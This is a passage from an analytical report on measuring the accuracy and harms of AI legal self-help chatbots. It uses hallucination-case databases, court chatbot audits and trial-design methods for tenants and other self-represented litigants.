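According to the complaint, she filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help, ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports. When the court refused to reopen the case, she used ChatGPT to start a new lawsuit. The insurer puts the cost of responding at $300,000, Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* reports.

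The insurer, Nippon Life, then sued the chatbot's maker, OpenAI. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, practicing law without a license, and aiding an abuse of the courts. It wants its $300,000 back and another $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. OpenAI asked the judge in May 2026 to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026)). The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish wrote about it.

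A ruling will help settle who pays for this kind of harm, but it won't show how common the harm is. In a Law360 article about the suit, summarized by Stanford Law School, the law professor David Engstrom said that policymakers should weigh an imperfect tool against the alternative, which for many people is no help. That comparison is right for most tenants and debtors, but Dela Torre had a lawyer. According to Nippon, the lawyer had given her the correct answer, and she followed the chatbot's bad advice instead.

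### What Charlotin's database counts

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began listing court decisions about hallucinated material. He had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The most recent split by type of litigant is for the United States. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on October 12 and counted:

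| Who relied on the hallucinated material | US entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented people | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as experts and judges | about 20 | 1% |
| All | 1,492 | |

The worldwide split in April was almost the same, with 803 self-represented people and 509 lawyers among 1,345 incidents, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice* (2025). The labels are mostly reliable. In 2025, a researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society rechecked 117 American entries for lawyers and other legal staff and found that two were about self-represented people and one was a duplicate.

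An entry doesn't necessarily mean that the court imposed a penalty. For *Martin v. Hawaii* (2024), Charlotin records two invented cases, two false quotations and a warning. Charlotin includes a case only if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated content, apart from a few judgment calls.

### Why the count is not a risk

A person deciding whether to use a chatbot wants to know what share of users get into trouble. Charlotin warns that the *AI Hallucination Cases* database doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. Both the numerator and the denominator of that share are therefore unknown.

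Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides about 955 American entries by 40 million cases filed since January 2023 and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. But nobody used AI in most of those cases, so the figure is a poor measure of the risk of using it. Clio also warns that the count includes only hallucinations that someone caught.

The rate is very different with a narrower denominator. The Decoder reports that people without lawyers filed 41,490 federal lawsuits in the 2025 fiscal year, and that software flagged 10.5 percent of a sample of federal complaints from 2025 as written by AI. If that share applies to the self-represented plaintiffs, about 4,400 of them used AI. The database has 294 American entries for self-represented people from 2025, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts*. That is about one entry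 for every 15 self-represented plaintiffs estimated to have used AI.

That figure is also unreliable, because the 294 include people in state courts, defendants, and plaintiffs who started using AI only after filing their complaint. But the two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, which shows how much the result depends on the denominator. The true number of users is probably large. In two Bay Area counties, more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits outside debt collection show signs of AI use, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). That count would not include people who only asked a chatbot for advice.

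The number of recorded cases, the top of the fraction, depends on who is checking. Suppose 500 people file papers with invented citations, someone notices 150 of them, judges write about 60, and Charlotin finds 40. His database will then contain 8 percent of those filings. If opposing lawyers start checking every citation, the number of entries could more than triple with no change in the chatbots. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that free tools make checking easier. Anyone can now look up a citation on the website CourtListener to see whether the case exists.

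Judges can miss these errors too. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, recalled a brief that at first "seemed to make a lot of sense" but cited nonexistent cases (Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*). In a dispute between two people without lawyers, the other side may not know how to check for them. Many eviction answers are forms with no citations at all, so a chatbot could ruin one without producing anything the database would record.

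For the same reasons, the database can't show whether the problem is getting better. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI for the decline. But new cases are added late. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) gave the total as 719 in January. *Commit or Abstain* (2026) later gave it as 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026 and so 939 from earlier years. Around 220 of those older cases, almost a quarter, therefore seem to have been added after the January count. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

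Newer models don't always invent fewer citations. In *Who Checks the Citations*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025. The best models, released in mid-2024, hallucinated 1.23 percent of their citations, compared with 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. The models available now may well do better. The errors may also have become harder to spot. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) reports that a federal appeals court wrote in February that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law.

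### Whether lawyers get harsher penalties

No published study seems to compare how courts punish lawyers and self-represented people for the same mistake. The available counts suggest that lawyers are more often ordered to pay. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries for lawyers, or 27 percent, with a median of $3,000. Bloomberg Government found at least 24 self-represented Americans with monetary sanctions by March 2026. The database has 294 cases involving self-represented Americans from 2025 alone, so if 24 is close to the full number, at most about 8 percent received monetary sanctions.

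Judges may be more lenient with people who never trained as lawyers, but those people's mistakes may also differ from lawyers' mistakes. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that hallucinations are often only one of many factors in a sanction, and that many self-represented people were also "vexatious litigants," who repeatedly bring groundless cases. Some of the fines may therefore have had more to do with the number of filings than with the citations.

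A fair comparison would match cases by the number of invented citations, any earlier warnings and how the person reacted when someone noticed. Reactions clearly affect sanctions. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 sanction on a lawyer and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Liu and colleagues call sanctions "reactive and unevenly applied," but there is not yet a good way to measure how uneven they are.

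The same fine also hurts some people much more than others. The $300 Jarrus had to pay is about a week's income for the average applicant in the Memphis trial.

### Harms that no database records

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, such as a fake citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing fact or precedent. A reader can check errors of commission against the record but can find omissions only by redoing the work, because nothing in the document points to them.

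A missed deadline is among the most damaging harms and leaves almost no trace. California gives defendants in most civil lawsuits 30 days to respond, but tenants in eviction cases get only ten business days. If a chatbot tells a tenant she has 30 days, she could lose by default. Her court file would look like those of the thousands of other tenants who never answered.

A chatbot can also give up a defense. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to concede, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A tenant might sign an answer admitting that she owes the full rent, even though broken heating entitled her to a reduction, and the judge would see only an ordinary admission.

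Bad advice about a settlement is even harder to detect. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may base its answer on a user's mistaken idea of the law. Suppose a landlord offers a tenant $3,000 to leave within two months, with no judgment on her record. The chatbot tells her she has a claim worth $20,000, so she refuses. If her real chance of winning that sum is 5 percent, the claim is worth $1,000 on average, and refusing also risks an eviction judgment, so the advice was bad even if she wins. If she loses at trial, the file will record the loss but probably not the $3,000 offer she turned down.

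Using a chatbot can expose confidential information in more than one way. The law normally protects what a client and lawyer write to each other, but showing it to an outsider can put that protection at risk. Dela Torre's alleged conversation with ChatGPT is now also part of a public lawsuit. The danger is greater for a tenant who has fled a violent partner if a chatbot puts her new address in a public document.

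Finally, a chatbot may encourage people to bring suits they can't win. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, Lee (2026) reports that lawyers for mortgage companies describe a wave of self-represented lawsuits full of invented citations and debunked arguments. These lawyers represent the defendants, so they aren't neutral. But if they are even partly right, some homeowners are paying filing fees ($405 in federal court) and losing months in which they could have negotiated with their lender.

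Nobody knows how common any of these harms are. Williams finds that existing studies measure how often particular tools fail, but not how severe the failures are or how likely someone is to catch them in time.

### How to record harms in a trial

A trial can do better than a database because the evaluator has a list of everyone who was offered the tool and everyone who was not. The first task is to decide what counts as a harm and how bad each kind is. As with the weights for net benefit, the evaluator should settle these grades in advance. They could look like this:

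| Grade | What happened to the person | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A problem with no lasting cost | A warning from the judge; a rejected form refiled in time |
| 2 | A limited loss of money or time | A fine of up to a week's income; a wasted filing fee |
| 3 | A lost right, a lost chance of a clearly better result, or a larger sum | An avoidable default; a defense left out; a good settlement refused |
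| 4 | A serious loss that is hard to reverse | A home lost despite a strong defense; an address revealed to an abuser |

The grades depend on the consequences for the person, not on how embarrassing the error was. A brief with six invented cases might lead only to a warning, while one wrong date could cause someone to lose their home.

Next, someone who doesn't know which group people are in should search the dockets for everyone in both groups, including those who never opened the tool. The search should cover the same period for each person, such as 12 months from the lottery, and include new lawsuits in other courts. An evaluator who followed only Dela Torre's original case would have missed the second one. Refused offers and leaked information rarely appear in dockets, so the interviews with both groups should cover them.

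The first search is worth doing soon after each deadline, because a court may agree to undo a recent default. An evaluator who finds a default should tell the person, whichever group they are in. This will slightly reduce the harm in both groups, but it would be wrong to let someone lose a home for the sake of cleaner data. The evaluator still records the harm and notes the grade it would probably have reached without the warning.

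Lawyers should then review every event of grade 3 or 4 and a random sample of the other files, perhaps 100 from each group. The random sample matters because a docket search won't reveal a missing defense. Each reviewer should read the person's account of the facts and write down what they would have advised before looking at what the person filed. Two lawyers can grade each file separately, with a third to settle disagreements.

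Reviewers may guess who was offered the tool, because AI-written papers can be easy to recognize. To make this harder, the evaluator can give them a plain summary of each filing instead of the original. The evaluator can also ask reviewers to guess each person's group. If they are right much more than half the time, their grades may reflect their opinion of AI.

The reviewers should see the chat logs only after grading, and only with the users' permission. To judge whether the tool contributed, they need to ask whether it gave the bad advice, whether the person followed it, and whether the person would probably have made the same mistake anyway. Court files are little help because they often don't name the tool. Vaquill's count lists it as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 entries for lawyers.

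These judgments help developers fix the tool, but they can't replace the comparison between the groups. Suppose each group has 300 people, and the reviewers find 24 serious harms in the group offered the tool and 30 in the other. They trace nine of the 24 to the tool. A report that mentioned only those nine would make the tool look dangerous. But without the nine, its group would have had 15 serious harms instead of the 30 in the comparison group, so the tool may have prevented about 15. Reviewers can point to someone whom bad advice harmed, but not to someone who would have missed a deadline without good advice. (With groups this small, a gap of six could easily be due to chance.)

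### When to stop

The plan should also specify what would make the evaluator stop offering the tool, and someone with no stake in the tool's success should decide whether to stop. Some errors require action the first time they appear. If the tool gives one tenant the wrong deadline, it may be giving the same answer to everyone in the county, so the evaluator should pause it, fix it and contact the other users.

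For harms that sometimes happen without any help, the threshold for stopping a trial should be a number of cases. If 0.5 percent of self-represented people would be sanctioned anyway, an evaluator would expect one or two sanctions among 300 users. A rule to stop at the fifth sanction would halt the trial only about 2 percent of the time if the tool were harmless, but about 70 percent of the time if the tool raised the sanction rate to 2 percent. A lower threshold would stop more trials of harmful tools, but also more trials of harmless ones.

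A count can only go up, so checking it every week doesn't raise the 2 percent chance of a false alarm. A rule based on the gap between the two groups needs a stricter threshold if it is checked every week, because the gap goes up and down by chance.

### What zero harms can prove

A company may announce that 300 people used its tool and none received a sanction. This is good news, but it doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the true rate were 1 percent, each user would have a 99 percent chance of avoiding a sanction, and the chance that all 300 avoided one would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent, which is unlikely but possible.

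The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If none of *n* people had an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, using the usual 95 percent level of confidence. The 3 comes from asking which rate *p* would leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no events:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

| Users with no events | The true rate could still be about |
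|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At a rate of 1 percent, a tool with 100,000 users could harm 1,000 of them. If the harm is losing a home, that rate of 10 per 1,000 is also nearly as large as the benefit in the earlier example, where the tool prevented 12 eviction judgments per 1,000 people.

The *n* should include only people who used the tool and whom the evaluator followed, not everyone who was offered it. In the made-up trial in which 200 of 500 tenants used the tool, a rate as high as 1.5 percent would still be possible if there were no events among the users. If the docket search finds only half of all sanctions, the upper limit for 300 users rises from 1 percent to 2 percent. If nobody looked for a harm, such as a refused settlement, the lack of reports is not evidence that it was rare.

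The limit also may not apply to other users or later versions. A tool can be safe for 300 tenants with simple rent cases and still give bad advice to someone in public housing. When a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, the chatbot is in effect a new tool that no one has used yet. The ChatGPT models that Liu and colleagues tested got worse at citations after mid-2024, so a clean record with the old model would have been misleading about the newer ones.

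## Testing the tool and its users before it reaches a court

A court can't run a new field trial every time a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, but it can rerun cheaper tests. These can also identify a bad tool before any tenant relies on it. Lawyers can score the tool's answers, ordinary people can try it on made-up cases, and court or legal aid staff can use it on old case files. Because no one's home is at stake, these tests are safe to run but can't show that the tool helped anyone avoid eviction.

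### What "99 percent accurate" meant

Beagle+, a chatbot in British Columbia, has a reported accuracy of 99 percent, as scored by lawyers at the nonprofit that owns it, the People's Law School. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) repeats the figure next to a description of Alaska's court chatbot and doesn't mention who did the scoring, so a reader could easily mistake it for an independent result about a court's tool.

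*Beagle+ fetches access to justice* (People's Law School, 2025) reports that Beagle+ scored 99 percent at its public launch in February 2024 and that lawyers later judged 99 percent of its real conversations legally accurate. The lawyers reviewed every conversation, which is more checking than most organizations could do. But more than 6,000 people used Beagle+ in 2024, so even at one conversation each, the remaining 1 percent would be about 60 people. The lawyers fixed roughly half of the problems by editing the web pages the chatbot draws on and the rest by changing its instructions. Those fixes help later users, but the account doesn't grade the errors by seriousness or mention whether anyone contacted the people who received them.

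The nonprofit has published much more detail about its tests before the launch. According to People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025), the team collected 42 difficult questions that real people had asked. The websites behind the chatbot answered some of these very well and others not at all, so the test also showed whether the chatbot would make something up. Three lawyers rated each answer for safety, meaning whether it was accurate on points that affect someone's rights or next steps, and separately for how much it would help the user. These are four of the seven versions they tested in late 2023:

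| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Very unsafe | Very valuable to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, first instructions | 35 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, second instructions | 41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, third instructions | 40 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, third instructions | 41 | 0 | 1 | 25 |

Two of these versions gave 41 safe answers, but one gave 25 very valuable answers and the other only a single one. The version with 40 safe answers was the only one of the four without a "very unsafe" answer. If one very unsafe answer does more damage than two unsafe ones, that version was the safest despite its slightly lower accuracy.

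A test of 42 questions also can't produce a score of 99 percent, since one error gives 97.6 percent and no errors give 100, so the launch figure must come from some other calculation. Forty-two questions are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a tool that fails one question in 42 could have a true failure rate of about 11 percent on questions of that kind.

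The team also tested dozens of versions of the chatbot on the same 42 questions, adjusting it as they went. This is a sensible way to improve a chatbot, but each adjustment may fix the question that prompted it without fixing similar ones, so the score tends to rise faster than the quality of the answers. An evaluator should keep a second set of questions that the developers never see and use it only for the final score.

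### Questions from real users and a rubric for each state

Real users rarely lay out the relevant facts in order, as lawyers tend to do when they write test questions. Kuk and Harasta (2025), in *LLMs & Legal Aid*, analyzed 3,847 questions that 1,252 people put to a GPT-4 tool run by Frank Bold, a Czech legal organization, in the summer of 2023. Half were 117 characters or shorter, and some were a single word, such as "rent" or "divorce." About 70 percent contained no facts about the person's own situation, although 35 percent asked for advice on what to do. These two percentages are rough because an AI model classified the questions and nobody checked its work. The tool didn't allow follow-up questions, which may have encouraged people to treat it like a search engine.

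If many users leave out the facts, the test has to include questions with missing facts, and the best answer will often be another question. Suppose a tenant in Los Angeles types, "I got eviction papers, how long do I have?" A rubric for the answer might look like this:

| Part of the answer | What earns full marks | What counts as a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Asks how the papers arrived. Gives ten business days if someone handed them to the tenant, and ten more calendar days if another member of the household took them | Gives 30 days, which is the limit in most other California civil cases |
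| Next step | File an answer with the court | Call the landlord and wait |
| Risk | The tenant can lose by default, without a trial | Implies that there will be a hearing whatever the tenant does |
| Defenses | Asks about repairs and rent already paid | Drafts an answer admitting that the tenant owes everything |

A tenant in Boston who typed the same words would need a different answer, so each state needs its own rubric, written by a lawyer who practices there. If the question doesn't mention a place, a good tool prompts the user for one. The reviewers can grade each error on the four-point harm scale from the previous section, so that a wrong phone number doesn't count the same as a wrong deadline. They should also date the rubric, because a correct answer can become wrong when the law changes.

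Grading a chatbot's answers is slow, as Alaska's court system found when it built the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) for probate cases. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reports that the project was meant to take three months and took well over a year. In one test, AVA suggested finding legal help through the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although Alaska has no law school. The team wrote 91 test questions but cut the list to 16 because people needed too long to review the answers. Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, gives the number as 15. Under one setup, 20 answers from AVA cost about 11 cents, so nearly all the expense of testing is reviewers' time.

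The shorter list has 16 questions, a mix of ones AVA had got wrong, complicated ones and common easy ones. It can be rerun in an afternoon and is a good way to check whether an update has broken something, but it is a poor measure of how often AVA is wrong. A chatbot that answers all 16 correctly could still fail 17 percent of similar questions, compared with about 3 percent for one that answers all 91 on the longer list.

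Stacey Marz, who runs Alaska's court administration, told NBC News that the court's virtual assistant, AVA, needed to be "100% accurate." No test can establish that. The court had hoped AVA could do what its human helpline staff do, but it settled for a less ambitious tool. The version it released in January 2026 gives only information from the court's web pages and links to them, and Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* tells users to check each answer against those pages. The court also keeps transcripts and may let an outside organization audit them and publish a report.

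### What an outside audit found in Nevada

Nevada's courts have already had such an audit. In spring 2026, Duke University professor Keith Porcaro and a class of law students worked with the courts' administrative office to examine the state's chatbot for family and probate cases, according to the summary of *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot* (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, 2026). They rated answers from 1,462 real user sessions on a five-point scale. Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) reports that about 46 percent were "helpful and actionable," meaning they were correct and gave a next step the person could take. One percent were harmful, meaning they were wrong or misleading in a way that could hurt someone who followed them.

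The results for Nevada's chatbot are more informative than the 99 percent for Beagle+ because outside raters scored answers to real users' questions, on a scale that separated harmful answers from useless but harmless ones. Counting every harmless answer as a success would give Nevada's chatbot 99 percent too, although fewer than half of its answers were fully useful.

One percent of the 1,462 sessions is about 15. The raters judged what might happen if a user followed the advice, but a transcript doesn't show whether the user did, or what the user would have read without the tool. Porcaro says the real test is how a chatbot compares with the other kinds of help people could use. An evaluator can partly make that comparison by putting the same questions to a free general chatbot, looking them up on the court's website, and having lawyers grade all the answers without knowing where each came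 from.

Few courts seem to be waiting for such comparisons before releasing a tool. Los Angeles launched a chatbot called CourtHelp in July 2025 and won a state technology award for it the following March, according to Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court chatbot CourtHelp wins Justice Chin innovation award* (2026). Contra Costa Superior Court (2026) released its chatbot, Coco, with a warning that it may not answer questions as well as a court employee would. The same is probably true of most of these tools, but neither the award nor the warning measures how well the chatbots answer questions.

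### Whether people follow the advice

Ten harmful answers in 1,000 could harm ten people or none, depending on what users do next. They might spot the mistake, ask someone else or not act on the answer, so measuring the harm requires testing how people use the tool.

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three online experiments with 288 people in Britain. All three used the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, each with one answer from a lawyer and one from ChatGPT. In the first experiment, 100 people read nine answers of each kind and rated how confident they would feel acting on them, from 1 to 9. Half knew who had written each answer. Those who didn't know gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. The second experiment repeated this part with 78 new people and found a smaller gap, 7.08 against 6.82.

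All four averages are high, which matters more than the gap. People said they would be fairly confident acting on almost anything they read. Telling them the source didn't make them more careful. Participants who knew that an answer came from the AI gave it 7.42 on average, about the same as the 7.30 they gave the lawyers' answers. If this holds for real cases, a label saying "AI wrote this" will not protect many users.

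In the third experiment, 110 people tried to tell which answers came from a lawyer, and they did slightly better than chance. Given one answer from a lawyer and one that wasn't, they would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to come from a lawyer 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct, so the experiments can't show that people trusted the wrong source. In one example, a homeowner asks about a metal fence that the council has refused to allow. ChatGPT advises complying with the council, but the lawyer replies that a fence within the normal limits needs no planning permission unless the house is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build, and a confidence rating would not measure that loss. The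 lawyers also had to fit their advice into a paragraph, which they would seldom do for a client, and nobody in the experiments had anything to lose.

The people in Owens and colleagues' study of Reddit posts had real cases, but few mentioned checking the AI's advice independently. In 15 of the 153 accounts, people compared answers from several chatbots, which is a weak check because it won't catch a mistake the models share. In about 30, people posted the advice on Reddit for comments before acting on it.

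The quality of those comments depended heavily on where people posted. Posts in the legal forums received only 2.5 replies on average, but two thirds of the replies discussed the legal substance. Posts in the forums about AI received 38.4 replies on average, and about one in nine did so. One user nearly failed to deliver lawsuit papers to the defendant because the chatbot had invented a court address.

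Most accounts don't mention checking, but some people may have looked up the deadline on the court's website and not thought it worth including in a post. The study describes how a self-selected group of people talk about AI advice, so we can't use it to estimate how many users of a court's chatbot would catch a wrong date.

### How accurate the tool has to be

An evaluator can test the tool and its users together with made-up cases. For example, 200 people could each get the same file: a summons with a date on it, a lease, a letter from the landlord and a few photos of a broken heater. They would fill in the answer form and write down the day it is due. Half of them, chosen at random, would use the tool. The others would use whatever they normally do, including free chatbots, because that is what the tool would replace. Lawyers would then score the forms without knowing who had the tool.

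The experiment is much more useful with a third group, who get a version of the tool with a wrong deadline planted in it. The evaluator counts how many of them notice. The case is fictional, so the error harms nobody, and the evaluator explains it to them afterwards. This would also test whether people follow Alaska's advice to double-check every answer, because the evaluator can count how many click on the link.

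The results give the accuracy a tool needs before it helps more people than it misleads. Let *U* be the share of people who find the right deadline without the tool, *R* the share who find it when the tool is right, and *W* the share who find it when the tool is wrong. People do better with the tool, on average, if it is right more often than

(*U* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*)

Two invented cases show how much this can vary.

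| | Without the tool (*U*) | Tool is right (*R*) | Tool is wrong (*W*) | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people know the deadline | 70% | 90% | 25% | 69% |
| Most people already find it | 95% | 97% | 25% | 97% |

In the first row, even a mediocre tool helps, because so many people get the deadline wrong on their own. In the second, a tool that is right 95 percent of the time would do harm. Marz's standard of 100 percent is therefore too strict for some questions, because it would exclude tools that are better than what people have now. For a question that the summons answers in large print, 95 percent may not be good enough. The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, so it works best for one kind of question at a time.

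Watching people use the tool also reveals problems that lawyers might not think to include in a rubric. Early versions of AVA offered condolences, which testers were tired of hearing from everyone else. Someone who finds a chatbot irritating may close it before reading about a deadline.

Volunteers given a fictional summons are calmer than tenants with a real one and have set aside an hour for the task. Online panels include few people who read English poorly, so the evaluator has to recruit them separately, perhaps through a legal aid office. Even if a volunteer fills out the answer form perfectly, the experiment doesn't show how a judge or a landlord's lawyer would respond to it.

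### Court staff with an AI assistant

Some tools are used only by court staff. The Default Assistant, which a Stanford team built with the Los Angeles court, helps staff decide whether a debt collector's request for a default judgment meets the legal requirements. The errors found in the team's audit, described earlier, show why staff might need it. Worledge and colleagues add that in a random sample of more than 90 requests, the court had rejected none for the reasons they studied, although six had defects serious enough to bar a judgment.

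The court receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year, and a file averages about 55 pages. The software first turns the scanned pages into text and finds the ones relevant to each requirement. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out quotes and tables from those pages. The software then checks that each quote appears in the file, discards any that don't, and passes the rest back to the model, which recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied." The reviewer sees the recommendation with the quotes beside it and makes the decision.

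Worledge and colleagues tested this on 66 law students. After an 80-minute training session that a court attorney helped design, the researchers randomly assigned the students to two rooms, one with the Default Assistant and one without. Everyone had the same checklist of seven requirements and up to ten minutes per case. The researchers had developed the software on 20 of the audited cases and kept the other 168 for the test, which avoids the problem with Beagle+'s reused questions.

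The students with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9 percent less time. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 to 94 percent, and time fell by about 13 seconds, from roughly 49. The same gain in accuracy means that the assistant removed almost half of the errors. All of these figures are correct, but a company would probably report the last because it sounds the most impressive.

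But the average includes many easy decisions about requirements that the collector had met. A debtor cares more about whether the reviewer catches a judgment that should not exist. Only 11 of the 204 case reviews in each group involved a defect of that kind. Students caught eight (73 percent) without the assistant and nine (82 percent) with it. The assistant helped much more with inflated amounts, where students caught 11 of 18 without it and 17 of 18 with it. It also led them to reject fewer valid requests, which mainly benefits collectors.

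The Default Assistant alone was right about 93 percent of the time, so the students raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some in cases that students working without it got right. Worledge and colleagues worry that people who use the software for months could come to rely on it too much, and a four-hour study can't rule that out. The researchers also swapped the names in 155 files for names that suggest a different race or gender, which changed the software's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

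The results in a real court could be better or worse. Court attorneys have far more experience than the students but spend only about four minutes on a case, and they don't work from this checklist. The students without the assistant were already much stricter than the court, so some of the improvement might come from the checklist and the extra time. "Accurate" here means matching the answers of the law students who did the audit. If the time savings carried over, the court would save about 500 hours a year, which would help debtors only if it used them to review cases more closely. The team plans a year-long study in the court itself.

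Small changes in what the software displays can matter as much as the model behind it. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of a legal complaint cut reading time by 30 percent without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries saved no time.

### The legal aid study and what it randomized

In early 2024, Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim published a draft of what they believed was the first field study of lawyers using generative AI. The study did not show that AI made legal aid workers more productive, although LSC's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid* calls it a randomized trial and 90 percent of the participants reported that they had become more productive.

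The final version of *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (Chien and Kim, 2025) reports that all 91 participants received paid AI tools for one to two months. A lottery decided only who also got "concierge" support, which included office hours, personal assistance and examples from colleagues. Law360 reports that 88 percent of the people with this support described positive effects from the tools, compared with 62 percent of those without it. The 26-point difference estimates the support's effect on people's reported experience. The trial can't be used to estimate the effect of the tools themselves, because it had no group without AI.

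The 90 percent figure also reflects the participants' own opinions, and only a quarter of them put the increase at medium to high. A lawyer who drafts a letter in ten minutes instead of 30 will notice the time saved, but may not notice the time spent correcting drafts over the following week. Participants who had received personal help may have felt somewhat obliged to be positive about it. None of these figures shows whether a legal aid office served more clients or got better results for them.

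The tools were GPT-4 and two legal products from the same period, so the study's findings about AI are now mainly of historical interest. Its finding about support is probably less dated. Before the study, women were a third as likely as men to use AI tools, and by the end the two groups reported similar results. Anyone planning a trial should decide in advance how much training and help users will get, since the same software could do well in an office where a patient colleague is available to help and badly in one without that support.

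A legal aid office could measure what AI adds by randomly choosing which incoming cases its staff may use AI on. It could then count the hours spent on each case and have an outside lawyer grade the advice without knowing which cases allowed AI.

### When a tool is ready for a field trial

The thresholds are a matter of judgment, and a trial with close supervision can tolerate more uncertainty than a public launch. A tool would have a strong case for a field trial if its tests had produced these results:

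- Lawyers from outside the developer's organization scored at least 300 answers to questions that real people in the trial's state had typed, and the developers had not seen those questions beforehand.
- None of the answers gave a wrong deadline or told someone to ignore court papers.
- The same lawyers, without knowing the source, found fewer serious errors in the tool's answers than in a free chatbot's.
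- In made-up cases, people with the tool took the right next step more often than people with their usual sources. This was also true of people with limited English.
- The tool's measured accuracy was well above the level it needed in the planted-error experiment, for each type of question where a mistake could cost someone their case.
- If the tool is for staff, they caught more real defects with it in the time they normally have, and the difference didn't depend on one or two cases.
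- All of these results came from the version that the trial will use, and someone will rerun a short list of questions after every update.

A tool that gets legal deadlines wrong should go back to its developers. A tool that is only as accurate as a free chatbot could still deserve a field trial, because a link to it printed on the summons might reach people who would not think to ask a chatbot.

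## Setting up the comparison in a field trial

A link printed on the summons could matter most to tenants who would never have looked for help, but a trial can measure this only if it includes them. Trials can easily leave them out, because it is convenient to wait until people ask for help before randomly assigning them to groups.

### Whom to include and when to assign them

The simplest eligibility rule covers every new case of one kind, such as every residential eviction case filed in a county against a tenant without a lawyer. Each extra condition narrows the group the result applies to. If tenants need an email address to take part, for example, the result won't apply to those without one. The conditions should use only facts from before the lottery. An evaluator can leave out tenants who already had a lawyer when the landlord sued, but not those who found one after the lottery, because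 the tool may have helped them do so.

The evaluator then has to decide when to hold the lottery:

| Time of the lottery | Whom the result describes | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| At filing | Everyone the landlords sued, including people who never respond | Shows what a link on every summons would do | Most people may ignore the offer, so the average effect will be small |
| At first contact | People who opened the court's website or came to its help desk | Many more of them will use the tool | Leaves out people who never look for help |
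| After intake | People who looked for help, answered questions about their case and agreed to take part | The evaluator can record language, disability and contact details first | Describes the most persistent people, who have already used up part of their deadline |

No field trial of a chatbot for self-represented litigants seems to have reported results yet, but a trial with Texas homeowners shows how much the timing matters. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that helped people appeal their property tax. Postcards invited 45,200 households in Dallas County to a website with filing instructions and evidence about the value of their home. The 645 households in the study all got the website, and a random half got a version with the chatbot. In that half, 78 percent started a conversation with it. The share that filed an appeal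 without hiring an agent was 50.5 percent with the chatbot and 41.4 percent without it.

The chatbot added nine appeals for every 100 households that used the website. But only about 14 of every 1,000 households invited by postcard took part, so it added roughly one appeal per 1,000 postcards. A county with a busy website should look at the first figure, or at the second if it hopes a chatbot will reach people who would otherwise do nothing.

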